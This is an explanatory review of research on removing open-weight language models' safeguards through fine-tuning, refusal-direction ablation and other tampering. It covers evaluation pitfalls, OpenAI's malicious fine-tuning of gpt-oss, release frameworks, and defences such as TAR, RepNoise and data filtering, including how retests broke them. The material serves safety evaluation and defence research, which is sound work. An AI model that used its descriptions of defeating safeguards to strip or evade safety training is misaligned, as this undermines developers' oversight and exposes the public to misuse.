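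A random seed determines things like the order of the training examples, which can affect a test's result. Qi and colleagues repeated published tests of two defences, TAR and RepNoise. The original RepNoise test had kept the examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues used the same code and settings but randomised the order, the defended model was in some cases almost as harmful as an undefended one in the worst of five runs.

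The TAR results changed even more. In two of the original tests, fine-tuning recovered none of the hidden knowledge, and in a third it recovered part of it, with accuracy reaching about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these tests five times, and the best run exceeded 60% accuracy in all three. The original results were within the range they found, so nothing had been misreported, but one run per test wasn't enough.

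Testers should repeat each fine-tuning attack with different random seeds, because a determined attacker can do the same. If an attack works with 30% of seeds, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, and five runs will all miss it about 17% of the time. Even if five runs all fail, the attack could still work with 45% of seeds, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Random seeds also affect results for undefended models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed, after training on the same ordinary instruction data with the same settings. Harm increased substantially in every case, so the seed mainly affected the size of the increase.

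Small test sets make this worse. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a model refused 20% of harmful requests after one run and 40% after another run of the same set-up, a difference of two responses out of ten.

### Weak searches

A defence can pass testing because the testers didn't try an attack that breaks it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the defence TAR, describes testing that was unusually thorough for its time, with 26 simulated attackers for biology alone that used different data, methods and settings. It also acknowledges that resistance varied with the training method. Even so, Qi and colleagues consistently broke TAR with a slightly different training schedule. They chose that schedule after noticing that TAR seemed to work by making the first few updates unstable, which suggests that testers should try to understand a defence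 before attacking it. The attacks also became more reliable when run with the same settings in a widely used training program instead of the TAR team's own.

A search can also overestimate harmfulness, because the highest of 40 noisy scores is usually a bit too high. If all 40 runs were equally harmful and each score had a standard error of 0.02, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.04 on average. The tester can correct for this by grading the highest-scoring model again on new requests. An error of that size would change little for the scores in *TamperBench*, but it could matter for a defence whose claimed improvement is small.

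### The choice of judge

The *TamperBench* team graded its models' answers with two versions of the StrongREJECT grader. One used GPT-4o mini with written criteria, and the other was a smaller model trained to reproduce such scores. The averages for malicious tampering were noticeably different:

| Model | GPT-4o mini | Smaller grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.62 |
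| Qwen3-4B, base version | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The main patterns, including the opposite effects of post-training, held under both graders. But Qwen3-4B would pass a limit of 0.70 with one grader and fail it with the other, so a regulator setting any such limit would have to specify the grader.

The measured change in safety also depends on the set of harmful requests used. Across 48 combinations of model and tampering, changes in the StrongREJECT score had rank correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety tests. General ability was easier to measure with a single test. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

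Even the format of a question can change the result. Qi and colleagues tested an early TAR model on hazardous biology questions. It scored about 25% when they used the standard format and looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. It scored above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, so the first test had missed much of the model's knowledge.

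### Tests that end too early

A safeguard that lasts for 500 fine-tuning updates may fail after 1,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists how long earlier studies fine-tuned their models and reports testing with more updates and more examples than any of them. It warns that such comparisons are rough, because studies also differ in their models, data and number of examples per update. One earlier study described its tests as extensive but gave none of these numbers.

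Developers of defences also tend to report better results than outsiders find. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that *TamperBench* cites, papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, while independent testers have found that the best defences last several hundred. Part of the difference probably comes from hyperparameter search and random seeds, since a long run with poorly chosen settings is still a weak test.

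Longer fine-tuning rarely makes an ordinary model look safer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, all four models tested either became more harmful as training continued or stayed at their raised level of harm. A tester can reasonably stop once the harmfulness score has levelled off across several seeds, or once the model has lost too much capability for the result to count. If neither has happened when the budget from the first step runs out, the developer can claim only that the safeguard withstood that much fine-tuning.

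## How do developers estimate what a model could do without its safeguards?

A developer can assume that a model's refusals will fail and measure what the model could then help someone do. This assumption is reasonable because *TamperBench* showed that hardly any refusals survive determined fine-tuning. If a model without refusals is no more help with a dangerous task than a good library, losing the refusals does little harm. If it could guide a beginner through the task, the developer has to rely on other safeguards or keep the weights private.

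### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. "Effective" means that the model is both able and willing to help. Ideally, they would ask the model realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers, but they know of no benchmark that does this, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Instead, they estimate effective capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests.

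As released, Llama-3.1-405B had 85% accuracy in biology and a 3% compliance rate, for a capability of about 0.03. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples left accuracy unchanged and raised compliance to 80%, for a capability of 0.68. The difference, 0.65, is the safety gap.

The table shows the same calculation for all the published biology results. The last column shows the gap when Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights instead of fine-tuning.

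| Model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | Safety gap | Gap after removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | No result |
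| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 | No result |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The gap widens overall with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but Llama-3.1-70B has a smaller gap than the 3-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen gap levels off after 32 billion parameters.

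A gap can be small because the model's safeguards were already weak. Llama-3.1-70B has a small gap partly because it answered 39% of the dangerous biology requests as released. In the Qwen family, the gap grows by 0.57 between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and more than half of that growth comes from the larger model refusing more often before fine-tuning. Capability after the safeguards are removed is more useful for estimating harm, while the gap shows how much a developer is relying on the safeguards.

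The capability measured after removing safeguards also depends on how hard the tester tried. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.53 after fine-tuning and 0.73 after removing the refusal direction. The 405-billion-parameter model has only a fine-tuning result, which may well be too low.

The stand-in has other weaknesses. A model that knew nothing and answered everything would still score about 0.25, because each question has four options. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The product also ignores the quality of written answers. Harmful fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on ordinary trivia questions from 93% to 70%, although its multiple-choice accuracy in biology didn't change. The 405-billion-parameter model lost only 5 points, so the product probably understates how much more useful the largest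 model would be than a smaller one to someone with bad intentions.

An honest customer could accidentally remove most of a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, doing as much damage as someone who trained it on harmful examples. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained the models on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%, compared with 73% after training on the harmful examples.

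### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but a determined group might also train the model to become better at something dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for this, using a method called malicious fine-tuning, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

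OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's best internal methods on a nearly finished copy of the model.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning for this training. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate on them to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. Further training then aimed to make one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI systems that improve themselves, but left it out because the model was far below a worrying level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

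Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, a level defined in its internal rules, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should be below High too.

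The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. A developer that tested only the released version could not have learned from those questions how much the model knew.

Even so, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. On the fourth, a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, it scored one point higher, a lead too small to mean much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on the same subject. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives results for the final version, puts o3 ahead on every biology test where it names a leader.

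SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. "Below o3" therefore fits OpenAI's own tests but slightly understates the model's ability given all the evidence. OpenAI adds that SecureBio, in a wider assessment that included hands-on testing, found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

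Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity than in biology. The model's score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to better use of web search. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the test questions, and searching rarely helped. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early, and a short course of specialised training didn't fix these general weaknesses.

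The size of the safety gap may depend on the kind of harm, since refusals may hide a lot of ability for one kind and almost none for another.

### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to comment on its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

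METR (2025) reports that an early version of ProtocolQA, a test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran it on every model. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also trained the model more on this kind of task and reported separately how much of the improvement came from removing refusals.

OpenAI rejected other ideas, such as running all the tests with a more elaborate set-up that picks the best of several attempts. It had already done this for some tests and expected little further improvement.

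The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR says it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

### The argument for release

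OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI's fine-tuning brought out about as much dangerous ability as a realistic attacker could.
2. The fine-tuned model was still below High.
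3. People could already download other models that were nearly as capable.
4. It is acceptable to release a model that adds little to the danger from existing ones.

OpenAI's effort to estimate what its model could do without safeguards was strong in most respects. Few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's, and the other approaches that Wallace and colleagues tried in cybersecurity added at most four percentage points. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited, the model had only basic tools, and more pretraining might have added knowledge.

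METR points out a case that OpenAI's study didn't cover. A biology company with more resources than the study's assumed attacker could retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

Attackers also have more time. OpenAI had to finish its tests before launch, while anyone with a copy of the weights can use methods invented after August 2025. The result is therefore better understood as an estimate of the worst case at release than as a permanent upper limit.

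The comparison with o3 is limited evidence that the model was below the High threshold, because METR describes o3 itself as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except ProtocolQA, one of four. The judgment that o3 was below High therefore depended a good deal on ProtocolQA, which had needed repair during the review.

The choice of baseline matters too. On the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. None beat 80%, the experts' score as a group, which used their most common answer to each question. The test would have counted against release only under a rule based on the lower score.

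METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, possible attackers and available safeguards. It later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not whether it was below OpenAI's High threshold.

The evidence that other models were nearly as capable as gpt-oss is stronger than it first looks. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the other three and made gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to the danger than it was. However, they compared only test scores, and a model could also add to the danger by being cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

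OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found to be generally weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive. Within weeks, the case for releasing gpt-oss had therefore become stronger, although the model itself was no safer.

Comparisons like this also become outdated quickly. In December 2026, Amazon (2026) released the weights of a model called Ergo, which scored 65.4 on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Opus 4.8, two closed models much newer than o3. These tasks don't measure danger, but the scores suggest that o3 is now a poor baseline for new open-weight models. If a new model is more capable than o3, the finding that o3 was below High doesn't show that the new model is too, so its developer needs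 to test it against the threshold itself.

The argument that a small addition to existing capabilities is acceptable is strong for a single release. Withholding gpt-oss would have taken nothing away from a person who could download Kimi K2. But the argument fails when it is applied to many releases in a row, because small additions accumulate. Suppose that models become seriously dangerous at 80 points on some test, that the best open-weight model scores 50, and that every developer feels free to beat the current best by up to 4 points. After eight releases the best model could score 82, even though each developer could truthfully say that it had added very little.

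Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did both, since it also required the model to be below the High threshold. Only the absolute limit can stop risk from creeping up in this way, but outsiders can't inspect that part of the argument.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI's study was unusual in 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta mentioned testing its Llama models for chemical, biological and similar dangers but gave no methods or results, that Alibaba published a brief check of how often Qwen2.5 complied with harmful requests, and that DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, nobody had removed the models' refusals before testing.

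According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google puts its open-weight Gemma 4 models through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models. But an open-weight model needs an additional test, because testing Gemma 4 as released would not show what it can do after someone retrains it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another open-weight model, has separate evaluations for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It also covers pre-deployment tests by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular. This testing is broader than that in the 2025 reports Dombrowski and colleagues describe. Its value as a worst-case estimate depends on whether the testers used a copy of the model that no longer refused harmful requests.

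The Chinese developer Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages as a safeguard. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then more people got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, presents this as an example for others to follow. A developer can still change its mind during the early stages. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, because it lets developers notice unexpected uses before the weights are public.

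Amazon's testing of its closed Nova models shows why the same test result can justify different decisions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes an independent study with nearly 800 participants that tested whether the model helped people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold but helped meaningfully with the technical side of planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

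That is a sensible response for a model that Amazon runs itself. If an open-weight model such as Ergo gave the same result, better filters would work only where users chose to keep them, so Amazon would have to change the model or withhold the weights.

In a statement for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon writes that it uses "maximal capability assessments" to compare Nova models with its danger thresholds. The phrase could cover anything from careful prompting to malicious fine-tuning, and these methods can give very different estimates of what a model can do.

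### Closed models without refusals

The developer of a closed model can run the same kind of test more easily than anyone else, because it has the weights and can either not train the model to refuse or train the refusals away. Developers call the resulting model a "helpful-only" version.

OpenAI has made several helpful-only models. Its gpt-oss model card states that the training used to remove gpt-oss's refusals had also produced helpful-only versions of other recent models, most recently ChatGPT agent, a closed system that OpenAI treats as High in biology. For the biology comparison in the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what someone might get from o3 by evading its refusals or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

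The study also directly compares an open-weight model with a closed model from the same developer, which is rare. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini, a closed model, the same training to remove refusals that they gave gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The two models had similar general ability, and without refusals they also scored similarly in biology, even though OpenAI had roughly halved certain biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining.

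For these two models, general ability was a good guide to biological capability without refusals. This gives some support to using an open-weight model as a surrogate, but it is only one pair, and the same developer trained both models with similar methods. The comparison also doesn't show whether the two lost their refusals equally easily.

A helpful-only test is most useful for estimating the risk from theft. It overstates the risk from ordinary customers, because their requests still pass through the provider's system-level safeguards. It can also understate the risk from a very capable thief, who might train the model further in a dangerous subject, as Wallace and colleagues did.

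### What official bodies and frameworks ask for

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied open-weight models in 2024. According to the summary of its report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions but advised the government to build up its ability to monitor the models and to act if they became more dangerous. That advice makes worst-case tests more important, because a government needs evidence of what the models could do if misused to judge when to act.

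*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. It adds that it is unclear how to estimate this harm rigorously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports OpenAI's finding that maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss stayed below the company's High thresholds, but adds that the strength of safeguards is still hard to evaluate reliably.

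The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns this into a procedure that developers can adopt voluntarily. It treats tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release and sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided that the risk would remain acceptable even from maliciously fine-tuned copies.
- In the yellow zone, it should limit access or release the model in stages.
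- In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

The framework also treats open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because a level that would be tolerable behind a provider's filters may be too high for a model that anyone can modify. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, training methods, available tools or form of release.

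Under the framework, developers do the heaviest testing when an open-weight model is more capable than the best closed models, run standard tests when the two are level, and take lighter measures when the open-weight model is well behind. This scale is open to the same objection as OpenAI's fourth premise. The best closed models keep improving, so a model that is "well behind" in 2027 could be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. The framework partly deals with this by having developers periodically review whether many small increases have added up to a large one, but it doesn't give a number at which they should stop.

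It is also unclear whether today's leading open-weight models would count as level with the best closed models or behind them. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by about three months, and developers could reasonably classify that gap either way.

### Whether outsiders can do the fine-tuning

The framework calls for audits with full access to a model's weights and internal activations, because auditors need to modify the model to test what happens when someone else does. METR had much less access in its review of gpt-oss. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft of the study, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. METR could criticise the method, but it judged OpenAI's fine-tuning from documents instead of trying its own. SecureBio was more directly involved, since it helped test the fine-tuned version.

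It matters whether an evaluator can fine-tune the model or only read the developer's results, because those results depend heavily on effort. If a developer reports that its best attempt raised a score by three points, an evaluator would have to fine-tune the model to find out whether a different attempt would have raised it by 20.

Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model from the day it is released, which is too late to influence the release decision but early enough to warn the public and other developers. They may never get that access to a closed model. A developer that doesn't want to hand over its weights could run fine-tuning jobs designed by outside evaluators and let them query the resulting models through a private service. The evaluators would then control the fine-tuning without being able to copy the model.

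Evaluators would also need to know what result counts as dangerous. METR recommends that developers publish their thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. Where new tests make that impractical, it suggests sharing the updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins, so that developers can't choose them after seeing the scores.

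## Do the training methods meant to resist harmful fine-tuning work?

Developers may try to train a model so that later fine-tuning can't undo its safeguards. Most methods for this modify a finished model, and so far they slow attackers down without stopping them. Filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data resists fine-tuning better, but it removes knowledge and doesn't protect the model's refusals.

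### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known method is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which several of the tests described earlier included. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* sets it out as one training loop inside another:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or the suppression of hazardous knowledge.
2. In the inner loop, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 updates. It picks each attack at random from a prepared set.
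3. The program measures how unsafe the copy has become.
4. In the outer loop, it throws the copy away and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave a safer model.
5. It repeats the inner and outer loops, 750 times in the main experiments.

The outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy's weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and E is the average over the attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain helps keep the model useful. It is the model's error in predicting harmless text plus the squared distance between its current activations on that text and its activations before the outer loop began. The two λ values set the weight of each loss.

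TAR uses a shortcut because calculating exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 further updates takes too much computation. If a model had a single weight of 2 and the attack moved it to 5, TAR would calculate which way to nudge the weight at 5 to make the attacked model safer, then nudge the original 2 in that direction. This assumes that the attack would still add 3 to the nudged weight.

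TAR's effectiveness depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. When L_TR simply rewarded a high training error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few updates, and the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead rewards attacked copies that spread their probability evenly over possible next words, which hindered the simulated attacker throughout the inner loop.

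Without any defense, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of questions about hazardous biology correctly. The version trained with TAR answered 28.1% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its accuracy rose to an average of 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks. Under the same attacks, the accuracy of a model trained with a standard unlearning method rose from 31.2% to an average of 64.9%.

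TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The strong results therefore concern hidden knowledge and are little evidence of whether a model will keep refusing.

TAR also made the model less useful. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points across the three kinds of hazardous knowledge tested, and the refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

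### Turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove what an attacker would build on. When a model reads harmful text, its activations carry information that helps it predict how the text continues. Refusal training leaves most of that information in place, so a little fine-tuning can put it back to use. Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to make the information hard to recover by pushing the activations for harmful text towards random noise in every layer. Its training minimises

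L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful

L_harmless is the error in predicting harmless text, which training reduces to keep the model useful. L_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. L_harmful is the error in predicting harmful text, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms.

Most of the protection comes from the noise term. Without it, a Llama-2-7B-Chat model scored up to 0.77 for harmfulness after fine-tuning, about the same as an undefended model. Training without the noise term had made the model worse at producing harmful text, but its activations still held the information it needed to relearn quickly. With the noise term, the model scored between 0.08 and 0.13 after six attacks of different strengths, compared with 0.47 to 0.74 for the undefended model. Extra safety training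 gave no protection (0.74 to 0.76).

Rosati and colleagues also set out four conditions for a good defence. It should increase the training an attacker needs, preserve the model's helpful behaviour, work against harmful examples the defender never used, and leave the model trainable on harmless tasks. The last condition matters most to a company that sells fine-tuning. The researchers found that RepNoise generalised to unseen kinds of harm only when the harmful examples came from the same distribution as the defender's data.

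### Leaving the knowledge out

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning often leaves a model's abilities in place and adds only a thin "wrapper" around them. If so, it may be easier to avoid teaching a model something than to hide it afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text.

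The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for key terms, which the team used a language model to extract from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. For the rest, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents decided whether each one contained the unwanted kind of biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

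The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the pipeline as removing only the relevant material, around 8–9% of the data. That overstates the filter's precision, because a word list also catches plenty of harmless science, and the team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

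The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. The team fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. It reports that they withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, which is good evidence that the models had never learned it.

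A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions written for the test when they were given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on a chosen subject much as RepNoise does, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

It isn't clear how much this limit matters. A person who has already found the right document may not need a model to repeat what it says. But human experts search better than novices. A model ignorant of a subject may also be worse at finding and combining documents about it, though Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this.

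Filtering harmful text out of the training data doesn't seem to protect a model's behaviour from fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful content removed, and these weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. The paper suggests that filtering may work for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. A customer could therefore still fine-tune away a filtered model's refusals, but the resulting model would know little about the filtered subject.

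A partial filter may also achieve very little. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, and OpenAI had cut certain biological data in that model's pretraining by only about half.

### What retests found

Casper and colleagues contrast claims that defences resist thousands of examples with outside tests that break the best defences after several hundred updates. The gap is partly due to the different units. With 32 examples per update, 10,000 examples make only about 313 updates. But for TAR, the gap remains when both figures are counted in updates. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 updates, and the retests broke it within 1,000.

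Those retests, which sometimes needed only new random seeds to defeat TAR and RepNoise, also cast doubt on the explanation of how the two defences work, because both models still contained the harmful information. If RepNoise had removed the information behind harmful answers, harmless training shouldn't have restored it, but 100 harmless examples brought back much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep likewise restored most of its knowledge of hazardous biology.

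TAR's dependence on unstable early updates is surprising, because its developers had changed the loss function to avoid this problem. They seem to have succeeded only against the attackers they simulated. The weakness didn't show in their average score because 20 of the 28 biology attacks that Qi and colleagues counted were variations on one approach using one dataset.

The side effects were worse than they appeared in the first tests. A later version of TAR responded badly to harmless biology questions, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

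*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested ten earlier defences, including RepNoise, which Rosati helped create. The researchers counted the training updates each model needed to reach 60% on a test of hazardous biology. The table leaves out the gentlest training setting, at which TAR and RepNoise didn't reach 60% within about 510 updates.

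| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Updates needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 48% | 10 to 30 |
| With RepNoise | 33% | 30 to 40 |
| With TAR | 29% | 66 to 126 |
| *Deep Ignorance* model, strongest filter | 41% | 126 at the strongest setting, not reached in 510 at the next |

TAR made the attacker do roughly three to seven times as much training, and RepNoise up to about three times as much. Part of that extra training only made up for a lower starting score.

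The two studies of filtering measured different things, so their figures of 10,000 and 126 updates are not directly comparable. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biology test, so it used harder versions that remove such shortcuts. Some of the improvement in the retest may come from the model learning to guess well. Even so, the retest's 62% is well above 46%, which is a reason not to treat 10,000 updates as a guarantee.

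### A limit on slowing attackers down

Rosati and colleagues also offer a theory of why these defences fail. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in steps that reduce its loss. Where the loss surface curves sharply, the steps must be small or training becomes unstable. The largest stable step is about 1/L, where L is the sharpest curvature. A defender who makes L 10,000 times larger forces the attacker to take steps 10,000 times smaller, which may be so small that they are lost to rounding.

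SpecDef is a defence that slows harmful fine-tuning without changing the model's answers. When it was applied to Llama-3.1-8B and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, ordinary fine-tuning wrecked the model before it could do what the attacker wanted. But the paper that introduces SpecDef also proves that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training with overhead that grows only linearly. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, and the paper concludes that a secure defence would have to work in some other way.

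The proof probably doesn't apply to filtering. Filtering slows attackers because the model has to learn the filtered subject, and rearranging its weights can't supply the missing facts.

SpecDef might still prevent accidents, since an ordinary user wouldn't be trying to undo it. But it also makes harmless fine-tuning fail, so it doesn't meet the trainability condition from the 2024 paper.

### Defences that fail without any fine-tuning

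Someone with the weights can attack a model without fine-tuning it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested such attacks against TAR and a defence designed to ruin the model during harmful training. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports large increases in harmful answers from three small open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining.

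This shouldn't be surprising, because these defences are meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning but leave the knowledge needed for harmful answers in the model. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing one direction from a model's activations can stop most refusals. Customers of a closed model can't reach its activations, so that weakness matters mainly for open-weight and stolen models.

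Researchers have also begun to train models to resist this kind of tampering. *INSEP* (2026) compares one such method with four others on Qwen2.5-7B and gives each method 100 trials to find good settings. This makes the comparison fairer than usual, because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A developer can also restore refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them. Guo and colleagues did this with ten safety examples. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, do so without any training. They extract a direction for safe behaviour from a model whose safety training is intact and package it as a small add-on to the weights. The same add-on can be applied to other models fine-tuned from the same base.

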